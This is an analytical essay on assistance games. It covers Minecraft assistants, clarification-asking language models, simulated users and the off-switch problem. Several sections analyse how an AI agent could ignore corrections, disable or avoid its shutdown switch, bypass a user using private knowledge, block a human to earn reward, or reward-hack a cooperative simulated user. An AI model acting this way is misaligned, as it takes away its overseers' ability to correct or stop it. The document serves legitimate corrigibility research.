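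AssistanceZero's network can only learn to approximate this calculation, but its training games contained suitable examples. In its search, the piKL human earns a point for breaking a wrong block, and it plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it has a reason to fix the assistant's mistakes itself. Over many games, the network could learn that a block the human breaks is usually wrong, and that the top of a wall is usually level. Its input also records which player last changed each cell, so it can distinguish a cell the human emptied from one nobody has touched. This should help the assistant avoid putting the same block back.

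The same reasoning can lead an assistant to ignore corrections. Suppose that in its human model, people are clumsy and break correct blocks 5% of the time instead of 1%. After the first break, the probability that the whole row is wrong falls from 0.20 to 0.18. It stays at 0.18 if she breaks more blocks, because she would be just as likely to break them if they were right. She is doing exactly what she did before, but this assistant never helps her remove the row, because its best guess is still that she wants the wall as it was.

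In MBAG, the human can at least remove wrong blocks herself. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, the robot places the last block and the human cannot undo it. They call a robot corrigible if the human can get whatever goal she wants from it, regardless of what it believed at the start. By this standard, their ordinary goal-inferring robot is incorrigible in the short term. The human's control over the result in MBAG depends at least as much on being able to undo mistakes as on whether the assistant learns.

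### How strong is the evidence on correction?

The video shows that the assistant can generalise from a correction to other blocks, but it is one of three clips that Laidlaw and colleagues chose to illustrate helpful behaviour. In another, the assistant digs out a foundation the human has outlined. In the third, the human starts a roof and then works on another part of the house while the assistant continues the roof. Laidlaw and colleagues also published full recordings of two of the 16 participants, in all four conditions.

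The survey asked participants whether they agreed that "the assistant learned from its mistakes", which is more systematic than picking out comments. But their impressions may be unreliable. It is memorable to participants when the assistant removes a whole row at the right moment, but when it fails to react to a broken block, they may think it is busy elsewhere. They may also credit it with learning when it would have removed the blocks anyway.

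A better test would compare how often the assistant removes related wrong blocks soon after a correction with how often it does so without one. It would also count how often the assistant removes correct blocks or rebuilds what the human has just broken. An assistant that overreacted to every broken block would do well on the first measure but badly on the second. Since the game records every change to the grid, Laidlaw and colleagues could probably calculate these rates from their existing data.

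Even a high rate would apply only to corrections about the house. When a person breaks a block, the assistant can still keep building, so we can't infer from its response whether it would accept being switched off.

### BlockAssist

Laidlaw and colleagues released their code and trained models, and the most visible project to build on them is BlockAssist. Gensyn, a company that builds a network for training AI across many computers, released it in 2025. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, BlockAssist follows the AssistanceZero setup, with a hidden plan and an assistant that uses tree search.

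In BlockAssist, by contrast, the assistant starts with little more than the game's basic commands and learns from its user instead of a simulated human. Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)* explains that after each session, the program used a recording of the game to train a model on the player's machine. The player then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Gensyn's test network recorded the contribution.

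Gensyn told players in its announcement that every block they placed made the assistant smarter. But the announcement, the documentation and the project's instructions contain no measurements of how much of a house the assistant built, how many actions it saved, or how it responded to corrections. It is also unclear how much of AssistanceZero's training method BlockAssist used. The instructions, in Gensyn's *BlockAssist*, include an example of an uploaded model with "bc" in its name. This may stand for behaviour cloning, in which case the model learned to imitate the player instead of learning to help.

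Huggop, a player in *Gensyn BlockAssist*, calls the project a "distributed extension" of AssistanceZero on a model page but gives no test results either. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining BlockAssist. The AssistanceZero code is also available on PyPI (2025), the main public collection of Python software, with its last release in October 2025. No other group appears to have repeated the human study, so the evidence that an assistant trained this way helps real people still comes from those 16 participants.

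## Can language-model assistants be built as players of assistance games?

Language models can already play small assistance games in conversation. They can list what a user might mean, estimate whether a question would help, and learn when to ask one by practicing with simulated users. Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper by proposing a method for training chatbots and coding assistants through assistance games instead of RLHF, but they did not test it. Other researchers have since tried most of its parts and have had the most trouble with the simulated user.

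### The recipe

In the recipe, the human and the assistant take turns, and each message is an action. The state is the conversation so far, and the game ends when the human ends the conversation. The goal θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model plays the human, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Both see the description. For a coding assistant, a set of tests could replace both the description and the judge, and the human might not see all the tests.

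Scoring the whole conversation should remove RLHF's bias against asking questions. But the assistant has little reason to ask if the user's first message describes the whole task, so Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using tasks too complex to describe in one or two messages. Long conversations bring back a difficulty from Minecraft, though, because a single score at the end doesn't show which messages contributed to it.

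Written descriptions allow much more varied goals than house plans do, but they are complete before the conversation begins. Real users often leave something out because they haven't decided it yet. An assistant trained only on complete descriptions may assume that users already know whatever they left out and could supply it.

The judge evaluates the assistant against the true goal, which should also remove the incentive to deceive, but only if the judge has accurate information about what happened. In Lang and colleagues' example of the failed software installation, a judge that read only the cleaned-up log would make the same mistake as the user. Hidden tests offer better protection because they run the software, which would reveal the failure. They also give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss, though only bugs that some test can detect.

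A prompted language model can serve as the human model without new recordings of people, although Laidlaw and colleagues mention that it could also be trained further on real chats. If the simulated user explains itself more clearly or patiently than people do, the assistant will learn to rely on that.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that plays an assistance game without extra training. It uses an existing language model for each step of calculating whether to ask a question or act.

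Their conversational assistance game adds an outside world, such as a kitchen or a collection of code, to the conversation. The user starts with a request, and the assistant can then send messages or act in the world. Both receive the same reward:

R = G(s, θ) − C

G measures how well the final state satisfies the user's intent θ, and it is zero until the conversation ends. C measures the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong help. The user sets C, and the assistant knows it. The assistant's answer ends the conversation in one version of the game, while in the other the user can accept or correct it. The assistant has no action that would stop the user from ending the conversation, so the game can't show whether the assistant would interfere with an off switch.

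Nobody can list every possible intent, so REVOIR keeps a short list of written hypotheses with weights. In the question-answering experiments, a language model writes five hypotheses and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to sum to 1 and treats them as probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, because typos and length often affect them.

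To value a question, REVOIR takes each hypothesis in turn and simulates how a user with that intent would answer. It updates its list after each simulated answer, drafts a response and estimates the reward. The average of these rewards, less the costs, is the value of asking:

V_ask = E[ V_act after the answer − cost of the question and answer ]

Acting can also provide information if the user is able to correct the result:

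V_act = R_act now + E[ R_act after a correction − cost of the correction ]

R_act is the expected goal reward from acting, minus the burden that action places on the user. This burden counts only when the user makes a correction, and is zero if the assistant's action ends the conversation. Under REVOIR, the assistant asks a question if V_ask is greater than V_act and otherwise acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected reward after new information arrives, while in the off-switch argument the term means only the gain over acting now.

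REVOIR was tested on ADAPT, a simulated household with over 230 objects, where an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, matching an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

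REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it began planning, while the other assistants could ask as they went along, so the comparison did not favour it in that respect. But all the users were language models that answered directly from a written list of preferences, and most people could not state their preferences that fully, even on everyday matters.

### When asking first is pointless

Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won. This could mean the men's team or the women's team, and the assistant gives the men's team a probability of 0.7. A correct final answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The user loses 0.1 each time they read and answer a question from the assistant or write a correction. Assume the assistant always answers correctly once it knows which team the user means.

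| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Answers, with no chance of correction | 0.7 |
| Asks, then answers | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Answers, and the user corrects it if necessary | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97 |

The assistant should ask a question first if its first answer is final, but answer immediately if the user can correct it. A question lowers the reward by 0.1 for every user, while a correction lowers it by 0.1 only when the guess is wrong, and the assistant learns the same information from either.

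This changes if a wrong attempt does damage. Let k be the total loss from a wrong attempt and its correction. Acting first is worth 1 − 0.3k, so asking is better once k exceeds one third. The loss from a wrong basketball statistic is far less than one third, but the loss from deleting the wrong files could be far more. As in Minecraft, the best choice depends on how easily someone can undo a mistake, so the assistant has to recognise which actions could do lasting harm.

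In tests with 380 ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers, even counting the corrections as requests. With the other methods, the total went up. When its answer was final, REVOIR reached a correctness score of 0.55 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The same model scored 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.62 when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed it the correct answer. A simpler method that took the majority decision of 20 attempts scored 0.56, but used considerably more computation than REVOIR.

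Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, letting it decide when to ask questions. Above the "low" setting it asked very few, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models use the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to check whether they have understood the request. If so, greater reasoning ability won't make an assistant check what people want unless its design or training gives it a reason to.

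REVOIR gets that reason from its estimate of its own uncertainty, which could be wrong. It sets the probability of a correction to one minus the highest weight it gives any hypothesis, so if it wrongly gives one a weight of 0.95, it puts that probability at only 5%. It also assigns no value to asking a question if all five hypotheses lead to the same response, even when the user wants something none of them covers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than acting if the burden of asking is ignored. But their proof, like Good's theorem, assumes exact Bayesian updating, which scores from 0 to 10 only approximate.

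### Learning to ask the wrong kind of question

A model can learn when to ask a question instead of calculating each question's value during the conversation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small "clarifier" to help a separate customer-service agent for shops and airlines. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order search, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer a question.

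Its reward depends on how much the exchange helps a language model predict the customer's true goal:

reward = (1/L) · [ log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation) ]

L is the goal's length in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. In one example, a customer wants to exchange some sneakers for a larger grey pair and pay with a gift card. When the clarifier asked the customer to confirm the exchange, the answer added no information and the reward was −0.05. When it asked how the customer wanted to pay, the customer gave the gift card number and the reward was 0.65. That answer raised the geometric mean probability of the goal's tokens from 3.8% to 7.3%.

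In early training runs, the clarifier found an easier way to earn the reward. It kept asking whether the customer wanted to add anything else, and the simulated customer was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal each time. The fault was in the human model, since the clarifier had found an excellent response to the customer it was practising with, though Deng and colleagues call this reward hacking. During training, they replaced the human model with a stricter one, which answers vague questions with something like "No, that's all" and gives details only when asked for them specifically.

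The clarifier trained with the stricter customer raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps to the average conversation. These figures come from 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the improvement is uncertain. Deng and colleagues also tested one of the agents with a customer who gave every detail at the start, and its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%. Most of this agent's failures must therefore have had causes other than an unclear request.

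One of those causes was bad timing. A passenger asked for a cabin upgrade with a budget of $600, but it was unclear whether this meant the upgrade alone or the total price. The clarifier asked about this only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The cost turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that it must get the passenger's confirmation first. Even well-chosen questions can't prevent this if the clarifier asks them only after the agent has acted.

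Information gain also rewards learning facts that don't affect the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR designed to reduce uncertainty instead of improving its answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, this version asked up to nine questions but never quite matched the correctness that the original REVOIR achieved with fewer than six.

### Putting a price on questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to take the cost of questions into account. One language model plays a user whose question has several possible meanings. The other, the assistant, can guess the meaning, answer for several meanings at once or ask which one the user intends. Its reward is:

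accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (number of words in the answer)

The accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant sees the penalties α and β at the start of each conversation. These penalties differ between conversations, so the assistant has to learn a rule that depends on them. Someone driving, for example, might want one short question instead of a long list of possibilities. This is in effect a small assistance game, because the simulated user and the assistant share a goal and only the user knows the intended meaning.

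Berant and colleagues generated 192 practice conversations for each question, picked out the successful ones and trained the assistant to imitate them. They repeated this three times. To decide which strategy was best, they averaged each strategy's reward over all the possible meanings of the question. Judging each conversation by its own reward would have taught the assistant to guess. If a question has two equally likely meanings, a guess is right half of the time, and a lucky guess earns more than a conversation in which the assistant lost some reward by asking.

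On a set of ambiguous trivia questions, the trained assistant asked a clarifying question in 55% of conversations when asking carried no penalty and in 18% when each question lost it 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model that was given the same penalties in its instructions, asked more often when the penalty rose, going from 24% of conversations to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often when the penalty rose, but it gave long lists of answers too often. The larger models knew more and answered ambiguous questions more accurately than the trained assistant, but they were worse at deciding when more information was worth the penalty.

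The conversations were very simple, with at most one clarifying question and a simulated user that always replied. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow stated costs, but not where those costs should come from. In practice, an assistant would have to estimate them for each user.

### Do simulated users prepare an assistant for real ones?

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the whole approach. Suh and colleagues trained small assistants through conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user, whose intent was hidden from the assistant. Two judges scored each conversation with access to that intent. The researchers varied only the simulated user, keeping the judges and the initial assistant the same.

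One assistant practised with a language model prompted to act like a person. Another practised with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a study, 283 participants compared the trained assistants with each other and with the untrained one.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user, against untrained | 50.6 ± 4.2% |
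| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1 ± 3.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with prompted user | 57.3 ± 3.8% |

Training the assistant with a prompted model as the user made no detectable difference to real people, although the assistant's rewards kept rising during training. Suh and colleagues attribute this to differences between how simulated and real users behave. Prompted models tend to write cooperative, well-organised messages, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. Further training on real chats, which Laidlaw and colleagues mention as a possibility, may therefore be essential.

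On WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, increasing the fine-tuned user simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 68% to 75%. Making the prompted simulators larger brought no clear improvement. Giving them personalities, such as an impatient one, helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator. The difference was greatest in creative writing and role play, where success depends on what the particular user wants, and was not significant in mathematics or coding.

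This is encouraging evidence for assistance games in conversation, but a win rate measures only which assistant people liked better. A participant who overlooks a mistake may prefer the assistant that made it, so the study doesn't show whether judges who know the user's intent make assistants more honest.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) removed the separate judge. Before each message, their simulated user privately rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5, and these ratings serve as the reward. The resulting assistant satisfied 41.4% of the items on WildBench's checklists, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge supplied the reward and 28.8% before training. It also needed less than half the computation.

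This saving has a serious drawback for assistance games. Naous and colleagues restrict the ratings to things a user could realistically notice, so that the ratings resemble real opinions. An assistant that hides its errors from such a user would earn a high rating, as it can under RLHF. The judge in Laidlaw and colleagues' recipe requires more resources, but it can penalise mistakes that the user doesn't see.

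### Learning to infer goals without labels

Deng and colleagues needed the customer's true goal to calculate their reward, and AssistanceZero needed the plan of every house. For most things people do, nobody has written the goal down. *MindZero* describes a way to train a language model to infer goals from actions alone. At each step the model lists several possible goals mᵢ and assigns each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is:

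Σ qᵢ · [ log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first part is high if the listed goals are plausible to begin with and a person who had them would probably have acted as observed. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when the model spreads them evenly.

Suppose a person picks up a second plate, which has a probability of 0.2 if she is setting the table and 0.05 if she is loading the dishwasher. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an 80% probability that she is setting the table. A model that reports 80% for the table and 20% for the dishwasher gets a reward of −2.08, while one that assigns 100% to the table gets −2.30. The reward is highest when the model reports exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the goals it lists.

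In a simulated household, a helper that used these predictions let the main agent finish its tasks 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 5.2% without the entropy term, and to 10.3% when the model could list only one goal. This is some of the most direct evidence that keeping track of uncertainty makes an assistant more useful. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash provided no speedup because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept changing direction.

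Twelve people then did tasks in the simulated household. The trained model, with only 4 billion parameters, made them 19.7% faster, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference between it and the trained model was not statistically significant.

The probabilities are still only as good as the human model behind P(actions | mᵢ), which in the household was another language model.

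### Helping people without inferring their goals

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tries to increase the user's empowerment without inferring the user's goals. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state. Someone with eight actions that reliably lead to eight different states has 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight lead to the same state, she has none.

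This is hard to calculate for real tasks, so Ellis and colleagues use a shortcut for programming. When the next piece of code is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To train it, they cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of each following token. The assistant learned to continue while the product of these probabilities stayed above a threshold.

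Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The product is 0.77 after three tokens and 0.23 after four, so the assistant writes three tokens and leaves the fourth to the programmer. This requires only programs that people have written, without ratings or a judge.

Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with a baseline, and 78% preferred it. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. It seems to have helped partly by suggesting less, which is a modest kind of deference.

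Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the human's unknown reward. However, the assistant hands back control when it can't predict what comes next, which may not be when the decision matters. For example, it may hand back control over an unimportant variable name because the name is hard to predict, but complete a familiar command that deletes old files, which could do lasting damage.

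An assistant that empowers its user can also take power from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that in grid worlds, assistants that helped one person sometimes reduced a bystander's control over events, including assistants designed to maximise the user's empowerment. The choice of objective mattered more when the assistant was more capable. A standard assistance game has a similar problem, since its reward depends on one human's goal and takes other people's interests into account only if she cares about them.

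### What developers have published

Google researchers have published parts of the method. Berant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Naous and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, trained an assistant with only 1.5 billion parameters. Both papers describe research experiments, and neither says that its method is part of how Google trains the Gemini models that people use.

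None of the work on conversation, goal inference or empowerment documents a frontier developer training a released assistant as a player of an assistance game. Some may use parts of this approach, since developers don't publish all their training methods. If simulated users have to be trained on real conversations, as Suh and colleagues' results suggest, these developers are the best placed to try it because they have far more of those conversations than academic researchers.

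## Would an assistant trained this way leave its off switch alone?

Nobody has measured this, because MBAG has no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Russell's argument that assistance games could be central to controlling superintelligent AI, but their experiments don't test it. For now, the answer depends on how much of the off-switch argument still holds when a neural network has to learn the components it relies on.

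Learning from a correction, waiting for permission and allowing shutdown are different abilities. The Minecraft assistant learns from a correction when, after seeing someone break one block, it removes the rest of the row. But it places blocks without waiting for permission. An assistant allows shutdown if it leaves people free to stop it completely, even when it believes its work is useful. A kitchen blender, for example, allows shutdown but doesn't learn from it. An assistant could learn from every correction and still disable its off switch to keep helping.

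In the off-switch game, refusing permission is the same as shutting the machine down, because the machine has only one possible action and the human can refuse it only by pressing the switch. In a longer task, a refusal prevents one action, while shutdown also prevents everything the machine might have done afterwards.

### When is it worth waiting?

If the human never errs and answers at no cost, waiting is never worse than acting. Real people make mistakes and take time to answer. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad, and let c be the cost of waiting for her. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

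p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e − c = p − e − c

Acting at once is worth 2p − 1. Waiting is therefore better than acting only while

1 − p > e + c

The left side is the machine's chance of being wrong. The right side is the human's chance of being wrong plus the cost of asking her. (Waiting also has to beat switching off, which is worth 0, so p must be greater than e + c.)

The table uses e = 0.05 and c = 0.02. The last column gives the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that the action is good once the human has pressed the switch.

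| p | Acting | Waiting | Chance the action is good if she presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 84% |

At p = 0.7, the machine should wait, and if she presses the switch, it should conclude that the action was probably bad. At p = 0.99, if she presses the switch, it should conclude that she has probably made a mistake. A machine that only maximises her reward would then carry on with the action, because it expects that to give her more reward than stopping.

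The machine has more reason to wait when the stakes are higher. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −1, the machine should wait until p reaches about 0.9993. This is reassuring for actions that could do serious harm, provided the machine knows how serious the harm could be and can tell a probability of 0.999 from one of 0.9999.

### Overconfidence

The machine can only use its own estimate of p. Suppose a network gives an action a 0.97 probability of turning out well, when such actions turn out well only 80% of the time. It acts at once and gets 0.60 on average, when waiting would have averaged 0.73. Its own estimates are 0.94 for acting and 0.90 for waiting, so they don't reveal the mistake.

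Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. If the network assigns a probability of 0.80 when the true probability is 0.97, it waits and earns 0.90 instead of 0.94. Unnecessary waiting loses at most e + c per decision, which is 0.07 here, while unjustified action can lose many times that. So if designers can't make a network's probabilities exactly right, they should prefer it to be slightly underconfident.

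Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to keep AssistanceZero's goal head from memorising houses, but their results don't show whether its 90% predictions were right 90% of the time. Even if its predictions were perfectly calibrated in simulation, they might not be with a real person.

But the probabilities may not need to be exact. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. The robot then had to adopt a new option, keep the old one or let the person decide. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never let her decide. Three robots that also kept track of their uncertainty did let her decide, and their decisions were similar even though some used much cruder approximations than others.

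Benavoli and colleagues treat the single-estimate robot as equivalent to a neural network and conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty. The conclusion is sound, but many neural networks, including AssistanceZero's, do represent uncertainty. The more serious risk for such a network is that its probabilities are too extreme. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if communication lowers utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. The formula above gives the same result, since 1 − p is then 0 and c is positive.

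### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities by new evidence, so it can never raise a probability that starts at zero. If the assistant's set of possible goals leaves out the true one, no amount of evidence will make the assistant give that goal any probability.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can undermine an off switch. A robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ.

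| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky option | 2 | −50 |
| Value the faulty robot calculates | 2 | 54 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

If the human orders the faulty robot to shut down, the robot may revise its belief about θ, but it will carry on, because under either value it rates the risky option at 2 or more and shutting down at 0. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and a loss of 50 in those cases lowers the human's average score by 2.5 points. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, her expected score is negative whatever she does.

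*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a related limit, for partially observed problems in general, on agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setup, the reward is 0 forever after shutdown, but the programmed reward is positive even in states that people consider catastrophic. Remaining in a catastrophe therefore scores higher than shutting down.

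Carey considers several repairs. If the robot is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order, the human can expect 0.9 points, because she orders the safe option, which a working robot takes, and shuts down a faulty one. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. Another repair gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

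A sign error is an extreme case, but Carey argues that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Carey also argues that a switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have already failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. The proposed solution is a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides everything else when it receives a shutdown command. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a system, but doesn't construct one.

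The Minecraft assistant has a milder version of this problem. Its goal head can give some probability to almost any arrangement of blocks, but every goal it can represent is a house. If someone tried to stop it because the computer was overheating, or because she would rather build alone, the assistant could interpret her action only as evidence about blocks. Written goals allow for more reasons, but an assistant that lists five of them, as REVOIR does, can easily miss the one that matters.

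A robot tends to be more obedient when its model of human preferences includes more features. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that received orders from a fallible human and decided whether to follow them. The human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

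A navigation system might account for travel time and tolls but not scenery. If a driver asks for a slow and expensive coast road, the system can't explain the request and treats it as a mistake. A system that also accounts for scenery, and perhaps for several things the driver doesn't care about, is more likely to find a reason for her request.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm later when none were. Carey points out that the test can fail when the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. If the human chooses the good one every time, the robot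 gets a perfect score for its predictions and then performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore the switch permanently.

### What does it mean when someone reaches for the switch?

The machine must also estimate e, the person's error rate. At p = 0.8 it should wait for a person who errs 5% of the time. If it believes she errs 25% of the time, it acts because 0.20 is less than 0.27, and it earns 0.60 instead of 0.73. The loss is the same as in the overconfidence example, but here the machine's view of her goal is accurate and it is wrong only about her reliability.

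Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If she errs 5% of the time when U is 1 or −1, she errs only about 0.3% of the time when it is 2 or −2. This favours deference on important decisions, but important decisions can also be difficult. They mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The stakes are high, and the toddler can't judge whether the car should stop.

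Some ways of learning preferences depend less on a correct estimate of human error. Milli and colleagues compared the ideal Bayesian robot with one that ignores its prior beliefs and picks the preferences that best explain the human's orders. If the second robot misjudges how noisy the orders are, its estimates of her preferences all grow or shrink by the same factor, so their ranking and the robot's actions stay the same. The Bayesian robot's actions can change, because the assumed noise determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior. So the Bayesian robot, which does best when its model is correct, can be less reliable in practice.

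People may also look unreliable because of how developers question them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who must choose between two answers she can't compare. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will interpret the change as an error, which gives it less reason to defer to her later. Developers could avoid this by letting raters say neither answer is better.

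An assistant trained in MBAG has no estimate of e for an off switch. The simulated human it trained with never pressed one, and the human-action head has outputs only for actions that exist in the game. Designers could add a switch and retrain the assistant, but they would have to decide when simulated people press it and how often they press it by mistake. If those people pressed it at random, the assistant would learn to avoid the switch, even if the training ran perfectly.

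In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give four conditions that together ensure an agent in a CIRL game shuts down whenever an attentive human would want it to. One is that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. Another is that the agent knows everything the human has observed, apart from one hidden variable. Both would be hard to guarantee outside a simulation.

### When the assistant knows more than the user

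In MBAG, only the human has private information, which favors deference because the assistant knows nothing that would justify overruling her. But a coding assistant may have read thousands of files that its user hasn't. In the file-deletion game, that sort of private knowledge led an assistant with the right goal to bypass a perfectly rational user half the time.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, which seems like a natural fix, can make the assistant defer less. In their example, a user runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has obtained one of two types of code. All six combinations are equally likely.

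| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She accepts on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask her only about type B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on the other two, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked.

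The assistant does better by asking selectively because the user can then infer from a question which code it has. Allowing more communication can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. If it can tell the user everything it has observed, there is again an optimal solution in which it always defers, but a capable assistant may have observed far more than its user has time to read.

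The user may have reason to object even though her payoff in the model is higher in all these games. Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may not capture everything she cares about. She may value having the final say, for instance, or the payoff may be wrong. An assistant that bypasses her whenever this raises the payoff removes her chance to notice the problem.

### Whose points count?

The off-switch argument also holds only if the assistant values the human's success as much as its own contribution. The PPO assistants rewarded only for their own blocks did not meet this condition. Laidlaw and colleagues consider such a reward dangerous because it could encourage an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

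Suppose ten blocks are missing from a house and each player can place one correct block per step. The table shows the total reward with MBAG's discount factor of 0.95.

| | Shared reward | Reward for own blocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| The assistant blocks the human and builds alone | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| The human switches the assistant off and builds alone | 8.0 | 0 |

With the shared reward, the assistant loses a point if it blocks the human and only a point if she switches it off, because the house still gets built. If the reward counts only the blocks the assistant places itself, it almost doubles its score by blocking her and loses everything if she switches it off. The PPO assistant trained with that reward doesn't seem to have blocked anyone, since the human model took about as many actions as it did when working alone. But that assistant built very little, and a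 more capable one might have learned to block her.

A small programming choice could have the same effect under the shared reward. In the table, the assistant still receives credit for the blocks that the human places after switching it off. If the simulator instead ended the game at shutdown, the assistant would lose all 9 points, and it would learn to avoid the switch. Ending the game there might seem obvious to a programmer, because an assistant that is off has no more decisions to make.

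### Acting from habit

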